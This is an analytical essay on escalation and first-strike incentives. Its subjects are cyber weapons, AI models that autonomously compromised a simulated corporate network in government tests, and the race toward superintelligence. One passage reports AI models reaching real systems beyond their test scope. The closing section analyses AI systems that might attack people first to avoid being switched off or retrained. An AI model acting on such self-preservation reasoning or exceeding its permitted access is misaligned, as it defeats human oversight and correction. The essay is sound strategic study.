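Healey and Jervis suggest that cyber weapons could play the part in a future world war that mobilisation timetables played in 1914. The German ambassador could see the red posters that called up Russian reservists, but preparations for a cyberattack have no such visible sign. A government therefore has less visible evidence on which to base a preemptive attack, but it also has no good way to confirm that its rival is not preparing to attack.

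### What weakens the temptation

A cyberattack rarely disarms its victim. Healey and Jervis cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who asks what an attacker would do after the first blow, since hackers occupy only virtual territory and the victim could send its army while still restoring power. American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests failed to stop the weapons programme, according to a Cato Institute paper. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian army used, but the army kept fighting.

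The effects of a cyberattack are also hard to predict. An attacker cannot fully rehearse an operation on the victim's network, and malicious software can spread far beyond its target, as the Russian program NotPetya did in 2017. If the access in the example has an even chance of working, the risk of war needed to justify using it at once rises from 23 to about 65 percent.

The victim of a cyberattack may not know who attacked it. This reduces the pressure for an immediate counterattack, and a government that cannot tell who is preparing to attack does not know whom to preempt. But anonymity also makes an attack less risky for the attacker. Anonymity protects the attacker least in a crisis, when everyone will suspect the victim's obvious rival, and a third party could use that suspicion to start a fight between the two.

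These doubts are weaker if a cyberattack comes just before a physical one, because an hour without radar or communications could matter a great deal when bombers are already on their way. Healey and Jervis think the most dangerous temptation is the belief that a state can blind or disarm a rival's satellites or nuclear command systems. They recommend applying Schelling's remedy of a second-strike force to these systems, by making at least part of them secure enough that nobody could hope to disable them all.

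### When cyber operations calm a crisis

Cyber operations have so far mostly given governments an alternative to force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but let American hackers disrupt Iranian computers. Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis call this use of cyber operations "pressure release". It works because a cyber operation usually kills nobody and can stay secret, so neither government has to respond publicly.

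They doubt it would work in a much worse crisis. Cyber operations have grown more aggressive over the decades and might themselves start a confrontation. A government facing a serious threat of war for some other reason may also take risks it would normally avoid. Once war seems likely, the advantages of surprise encourage early attacks, which is the "escalation inversion" in their paper's title.

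Pressure release can even increase the danger of a first strike. Surveys found Americans much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a bombing that did the same damage. Healey and Jervis point out that a rival who believes this may conclude that a cyberattack carries little risk and is worth launching.

The evidence for pressure release is stronger because it comes from many real incidents. The escalation inversion has had no clear test, since the major cyber powers have not come close to war with each other since cyber weapons have existed. Russia's 2022 satellite attack shows that a government may use a cyber weapon at the start of a war, but Russia had already decided to invade. Schneider's crisis games give some reason to doubt the inversion.

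### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. The security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of "hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. Defenders benefit too. Developers of the Linux operating system patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

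Faster discovery of software flaws can either raise or lower the pressure to use access before it disappears. If patches have a 30 percent chance of removing each way in during a given week, an attacker with one way in has a 70 percent chance of keeping it that week. An attacker with three independent ways in has a 97 percent chance of keeping at least one, so it can wait. A state with strong AI can also look for replacements. Faster discovery therefore gives the stronger side less reason to hurry and the weaker side more, because the weaker side has few flaws to exploit. The weaker side also has more to fear from a surprise attack.

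Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, because somebody has to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every machine. Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a month and each takes three months to fix. At any time, about 300 are unfixed. If AI raises discoveries to 1,000 a month and cuts the repair time to one month, the number of unfixed flaws rises to about 1,000. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that finding flaws can make an organisation less safe if it has no process for fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

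This lag raises the first-strike advantage while it lasts. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, defenders are likely to catch up as they adopt the same tools. That would help in the long run, but a rival who expects defenders to catch up has a limited time to use that advantage.

Attackers do not seem to need new flaws yet. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but none exploited new flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These were everyday intrusions, so they show what attackers can already do with little effort, but not what a government would save for the start of a war.

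### Models that take over a network unaided

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could break into a well-defended system. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, the network contained no deliberate weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

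The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no password for the network. They had to obtain the data that protects the password of the research department's main administrator, which would give them control of the department's Windows machines. AISI told them this goal but gave them no other help. They formed and tested ideas about the defences and built or repaired their own tools.

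| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In April, the best model had completed an easier, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts.

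The test conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not expect the same results. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other limits. The network had automatic protection software but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

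The absence of responders matters most for judging a first strike, because surprise depends on nobody noticing the attack in time. AISI did not measure how likely a security team would be to notice the intruder, but if the chance were 10 percent in each hour, the team would catch a 15-hour attack about 80 percent of the time and a five-hour attack about 40 percent of the time.

Even with these limits, the result probably raises the first-strike advantage. A government that can prepare a new intrusion in a day can create an attack after a crisis has begun. The same ability makes existing access less valuable, because the government can hope to replace it. But taking over a small company's network is still far from disabling an army, which has many networks and can often fight without some of them.

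*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help more. For instance, an attack takes time and defenders can watch their own networks, but an attacker can choose when and whom to strike. The answer may also depend on what a government allows its AI to do in defence.

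### The patcher, the scout and the counterattacker

An automated defender could be a patcher, a scout or a counterattacker. A patcher repairs its owner's systems and isolates machines that may be infected. A scout searches a rival's network for signs of a coming attack. A counterattacker may disable the rival's systems when it detects an attack.

| | Where it acts | Result of a false alarm | Effect on the first-strike advantage |
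|---|---|---|---|
| **Patcher** | Its owner's networks | An outage at home | Lowers it, by leaving the rival less to gain from surprise |
| **Scout** | The rival's networks, without damaging them | More intrusions that the rival may discover | Mixed, because the same access gives warning and allows an attack |
| **Counterattacker** | The rival's networks, by disabling them | An unprovoked attack | Raises it, because each side must fear that the other will disable it first |

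Britain is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. It would also block malicious websites automatically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

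Even an AI that only patches systems needs limits. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that attackers can automate more freely because an attack either works or fails, while a defender's mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). He therefore wants a person to weigh each action. The NCSC advises organisations to judge automation partly by how far its effects reach and whether people can reverse them. An attacker could also fake an attack to trick the AI into cutting off its owner's network.

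A state that patches all its vulnerabilities in the first days of a crisis may prompt a rival with access to its networks to use that access before losing it, so patching steadily in peacetime is safer.

A program that scouts a rival's network can look like preparation for an attack, even if the state that sent it only wants warning of one. A satellite can photograph an airfield without entering it, but the program has to break into the network, and if it can read files there, it can often delete them or install more harmful software. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma, in which states enter each other's networks to protect themselves, discover each other's intrusions, and respond with more.

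An intrusion is more alarming when peaceful rivals rarely do the same thing. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is preparing to attack, and then finds A's scout in its air-defence network. An attacker would have placed one there 95 percent of the time. If a peaceful A would have done so 80 percent of the time, the discovery should raise B's estimate only to 12 percent. If a peaceful A would have done so only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 51 percent. Routine spying is therefore less alarming than a sudden search of networks that spies normally leave alone, and a scout might make such a search in a crisis.

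Even at 12 percent, B has to worry about what A could now do with the access. A scout can also reassure its owner by showing that the rival's forces have received no unusual orders. But it reassures only the side that breaks in, unlike the shared radar screens that Burns imagined.

An AI model used for reconnaissance may also enter a system it was not meant to reach. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. If that happened during a military agency's test, the system's owner might not believe it was an accident.

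An AI system that counterattacks carries all the risks of a hair trigger, and it may also misidentify the attacking country, since attackers often work through hijacked machines in other countries. If it acts three times a year and identifies the attacker correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance that it attacks an innocent country at least once in five years is about 54 percent. Delaying its response is also risky, because it may lose its access to the rival's systems. A rival that knows about the system has a reason to disable it early or to build one too.

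Since 2018 the US military has had a policy of "defending forward", in which human operators disrupt hostile hackers on foreign networks. Supporters expect the policy to make rivals back down. An essay in Lawfare argues that the main powers all regard cyber offence as vital, which leads to a spiral of escalation. Governments keep most of these operations secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell which view is right or how much authority governments have given their software.

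### A hypothetical crisis

In a hypothetical example, states A and B are quarrelling over an island. Each has a program scouting the other's air-defence network. Each program treats additional probes of its own side's network as a sign of attack and responds a minute later by sending 1.5 times as many additional probes into the other side's network. A has also authorised its program to disable B's air-defence network if B's additional probes exceed 300 a minute.

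Two patrol boats collide. A's officers tell their scout to look a little harder, and it sends 20 additional probes a minute.

| Minute | Who responds | Additional probes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20 |
| 1 | B | 30 |
| 2 | A | 45 |
| 3 | B | 68 |
| 4 | A | 101 |
| 5 | B | 152 |
| 6 | A | 228 |
| 7 | B | 342 |

In the eighth minute, A's program disables B's air defences. B's commanders lose their radar picture, conclude that bombers are coming and must decide whether to fire missiles at A's airfields. Neither government wanted a war, and both programs followed their instructions, as the drone swarms do in a flash war.

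Even if B changes nothing, A could stop the spiral by limiting its scout to 100 additional probes a minute. B's scout would then never send more than 150, and A's program would never reach its trigger.

A delay also helps, though it does not stop the spiral by itself. If A's scout may increase its probing only once an hour, B reaches 342 after three hours instead of seven minutes. Somebody still has to use that time to call the other side. Healey and Jervis note that the "cyber hotline" between Washington and Moscow is suited to political messages rather than a fast-moving crisis, and they recommend new links. A can safely wait only if it could keep fighting after losing its network. A also has to worry about criminals, and like Schelling's two watchmen, A and B may both react faster because of them.

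The limit on the program's authority matters most. Suppose that 300 additional probes a minute mean a real attack one time in three. Disabling B's network would save A 20 points if the attack is real but lose it 50 if it is not, so A should do it only if it is at least 71 percent sure of an attack. Disconnecting its own air defences from outside networks would save A 15 points in a real attack and lose it 2 in a false alarm, so A should do that if the chance of an attack is above 12 percent. A can therefore let the program disconnect the air defences at once, but should leave any attack on B to people with better evidence.

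B's scout would then suddenly lose sight of A's air defences, and B might take this as a sign that A was about to attack. A should tell B what it has done and why, through a channel that neither program controls.

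## The race to superintelligence as a reason to strike first

A country might also attack a rival because the rival is about to build an AI system that would let it dominate everyone else, even if there is no crisis and no enemy attack in sight. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national-security official in the Obama administration, called on the United States to prepare for this. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that the proposal included strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Stokes accepted that such strikes might start a general war.

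If AI systems take over most of the research on their successors, a country with slightly better AI could pull far ahead within months and might then design weapons or defences that no rival could match. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this as a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a state get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. A rival that expects this has a reason to sabotage the leader's programme while it still can. It cannot see exactly how far the leader has got, so it may act much too early.

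That part of the argument is preventive. The rival faces a closing window, as Germany did in 1914, but this one might close within months, and nobody knows when.

Reciprocal fear begins when the leader comes to expect an attack because it is ahead. Even if it never meant to attack anyone, it could now disable the rival's missiles or hackers first. It could instead hide its work and hurry, but that would frighten the rival more. The pressure to strike first depends on the size of the first-strike advantage. A leader that keeps copies of its AI in many places loses less if it is attacked, so it can wait more safely.

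Both fears depend on what governments believe AI can do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses a given threshold first. China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI is always nearly as good as America's. But in RAND crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, so their belief gave them a reason both to act aggressively and to skip some of the checks on doing so.

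### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training of a new model, then attack the data centres' power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none should think the bid worth making. Hendrycks and his co-authors maintain that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

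The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a government that relies on MAIM cannot follow Schelling's advice to wait when in doubt. It must act before its rival builds superintelligence, because afterwards it may be too weak to act.

Critics object that nobody knows where the red line is. AI improves gradually, and no single test shows when a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest drawing the line where AI takes over AI research, and reply that deterrence has worked with vague lines before. But AI agents already do much of the engineering, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out, so this line is also a matter of degree. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, offers a better starting point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and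 colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He would tie threats to agreed safety and security standards, so that a government would know beforehand what might bring an attack.

Progress is also hard to observe. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The MAIM proposal relies on espionage and inspections, and a project that needs thousands of people and enormous amounts of electricity is certainly hard to keep secret. But the remaining uncertainty can still lead a government to act early. Suppose its estimate of when its rival will succeed can be wrong by a year either way, and sabotage takes three months to work. To be safe, it must act when it thinks success is 15 months away, even though the rival might really be 27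 months away.

Sabotage may not work for long either. An AI company can spread its computing over many sites, and copies of its models and methods survive the loss of a building. If each act of sabotage has an 80 percent chance of delaying a rival by six months, a three-year delay requires six successes in a row, and the chance of that is about 26 percent. Hendrycks and his colleagues reply that the largest data centres are expensive and difficult to hide or bury, and that a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI if it had to. They concede a lot with the second reply, since threatening other targets would mean an ordinary confrontation between nuclear powers.

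The pressure to act early is probably the most serious problem. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists hardening and concealing facilities among the ways to avert an attack on an AI programme. Under MAIM, a rival could see those precautions as an attempt to escape deterrence and attack before they were finished. To limit the damage, the MAIM proposal calls for putting data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. This would make an attack less deadly but could also make it more tempting.

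MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep them calm.

### The Suicide Region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two countries that do not attack each other. Moving first means switching on an AGI before the rival does, even if it might be unsafe. A mistake would ruin both countries, but in the model the size of that disaster does not slow them down.

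Let V be the value of a working AGI and I the cost of deploying it. With probability π the system does what its makers want, and otherwise a disaster costs each country D. The country that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The two payoffs are

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

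V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and D is the cost to the attacker if it fails. A country that waits survives, so waiting is worth 0, and a first strike makes sense only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

This threshold rises with the cost of war. It also becomes enormous as π approaches zero, which is the effect of a second-strike force.

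Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.5, D is 100 and the loser of the AI race gets nothing. The nuclear threshold is then 120 and the AI threshold is 20. If the AGI is worth 70, a country that deploys it loses 25 points on average, but it would lose 50 if its rival deployed first, so it deploys. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region" because a country in it deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. If D rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises to 1,020 and the bottom stays at 20.

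The contrast with nuclear weapons is less fair than it looks. The nuclear player compares striking with peace, while the AI player compares deploying with having its rival deploy. Schelling's whole point about crises was that a frightened government makes the second kind of comparison with nuclear weapons too. The two cases can be put on the same footing by letting q be the chance that the rival will deploy if this country waits. If the loser still gets nothing, the threshold becomes

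V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π.

| Chance that the rival goes ahead, q | Threshold if disaster costs 100 | Threshold if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

A worse disaster makes both sides more careful in every row of the table except the bottom one, where the country is certain that its rival will not hold back and the effect disappears. The suicide region is the range in which the race is a stag hunt.

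Tan defends the bottom row by assuming that the race is already under way, so each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. In an earlier model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at RAND, which starts before the race, restraint can last if the danger from AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Which model fits depends on whether the race has begun, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it has begun in earnest. They see little public evidence that China is rushing to superintelligence, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

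The race gets worse when a country believes it is more cautious than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, deploying first seems to prevent 10 percentage points of risk. With D at 100, that is worth 10 points, which offsets the whole downside of deployment and lowers the threshold from 20 to zero. Because this benefit grows with D, such a country races faster the more it fears disaster.

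Tan considers several remedies. A country could put down a deposit that it would lose if it deployed an AGI without a safety certificate, but the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which nobody could pay. Sharing the winnings is more practical, at least in theory. In Tan's example, promising the loser about 45 percent would make each country wait until deployment was worth the risk for the two countries combined. Inspections help while both countries are far from success, but they could backfire near the end, because a country that learns its rival is about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

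### What the loser could still do

The model assumes that the loser of the race cannot retaliate. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining helped explain why preemptive wars are rare, disputes this assumption in Kreps and colleagues' collection. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. A country that became vastly richer through AI would face the same danger from any nuclear-armed rival.

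To escape retaliation, the winner would have to destroy all the loser's weapons at once or stop nearly every one in flight. Either operation would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the odds of success. The loser could also cheaply make the problem harder by choosing a route of attack with a coin flip, keeping submarines in an inland lake, or hiding bombs on the seabed or inside the winner's territory.

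If these weapons let the loser keep 40 percent of what is at stake, the threshold in Tan's model rises from 20 to 100. At 50 percent, nobody gains by being first. But D still cancels if each country is certain the other will deploy. Retaliation can discourage a country from trying to dominate its rivals, but it doesn't protect against an AGI that goes wrong by accident.

Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how people might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule the possibility out, but it doesn't much help a leader deciding whether to risk nuclear war, who would need to be confident that the plan would work.

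Even a small chance, however, can frighten the side that is losing the race. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis" if AI makes nuclear forces look less safe. Some of his countermeasures could add to those fears. For example, a government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports would struggle to believe it was there only for retaliation.

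### Doubts about preventive war

Strategists disagree widely about whether fear of a rival's AI would lead to war. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and, at the other, a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette that thinks preventive war is unlikely.

Rendall and his co-authors lean towards doubting that the race would lead a state to strike first. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and they expect many leaders to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The last two reasons seem strong, but the first is getting weaker, as Stokes's proposal shows.

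War would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and quickly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might accept a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority. A conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is easier to imagine. Governments already fear a war there. If each side also thought that losing Taiwan meant losing the AI race, each would have less reason to back down.

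It is unclear whether a faster race would be safer. In the RAND and Perry World House essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to superintelligence, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Her argument depends heavily on openness, because a fast race in secret would leave each side just as uncertain and with less time to check. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and governments cut corners.

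### Demonstrating restraint

A leading country could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this and find it very difficult if rivals are sure that the United States will become dominant.

A country cannot prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 points to a peaceful America. An aggressive America would gain the same 100 points and perhaps another 1,000 from dominating its rivals later. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful America would make, so rivals could not tell which one they faced. A public promise is slightly better because breaking it harms a country's reputation, but a country that dominates the world may not care. Rivals also have to worry about the next president, or about how power might change the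 current one.

Escrow would create a more direct incentive. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. However, the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and a dominant country might simply take them back.

The most complete reassurance would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it even when their operators ask. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also need proof that there were no secret systems, and that the approved ones would not help build a successor that lacked the same limits. Even an AI limited to ordinary science might invent something with a military use.

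Hardware could eventually supply some of the proof. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with an extra processor that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Two groups of countries that distrust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. If inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But this technology may take several years to develop, and the window could close before then.

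Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals doubt that domination is possible. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it to destroy others. The combined risk is 24 percent. If the rival would lose 100 points under domination and 20 points in a preventive war that removed the danger, it attacks when the risk is above 20 percent. Restraint that lowers the chance of the United States using its advantage this way from 50 to 30 percent reduces the combined risk to about 14 percent, and the rival waits. If the rival were certain of the first two steps, the same restraint would leave the risk at 30 percent, and it would still attack.

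### When people and an AI system fear each other

People and an AI system with goals of its own could face the same problem. People might want to switch off or retrain the system before it became too powerful to control. A system that expected this would have a reason to disable them first. Rendall and colleagues note that both sides might face this pressure even if both preferred to cooperate.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein modelled conflict between humans and AI systems as a game in which each side can leave the other alone or attack. They argue that under present law the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI system gains little from peace if it owns nothing, cannot enforce an agreement, and its owner may delete it at any time.

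Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. In an invented example, a successful surprise attack is worth 60 points to either side, and each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. If living side by side is worth 4 points a year, lasting peace is worth 40, so attacking is the better choice. If trade raises this to 10 points a year, peace is worth 100, and a side that trusts the other not to attack will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would do less to prevent war, because people would have as much reason as before to break their word, whereas a side that cheats in trade loses all the later deals.

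Trade would remove the temptation to attack a peaceful partner but not the fear of being attacked, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

The main objection is that an AI system may stop needing people. Once it can do every job better and more cheaply than they can, it might gain more by taking the land and energy they use than by paying for their work. If trade were then worth only 5 points a year to the system, lasting peace would be worth 50 points, less than the 60 from attacking. The property it had earned would also make an attack easier. People can foresee this too, which would give them a reason to switch the system off while they still could, and the system could expect them to try.
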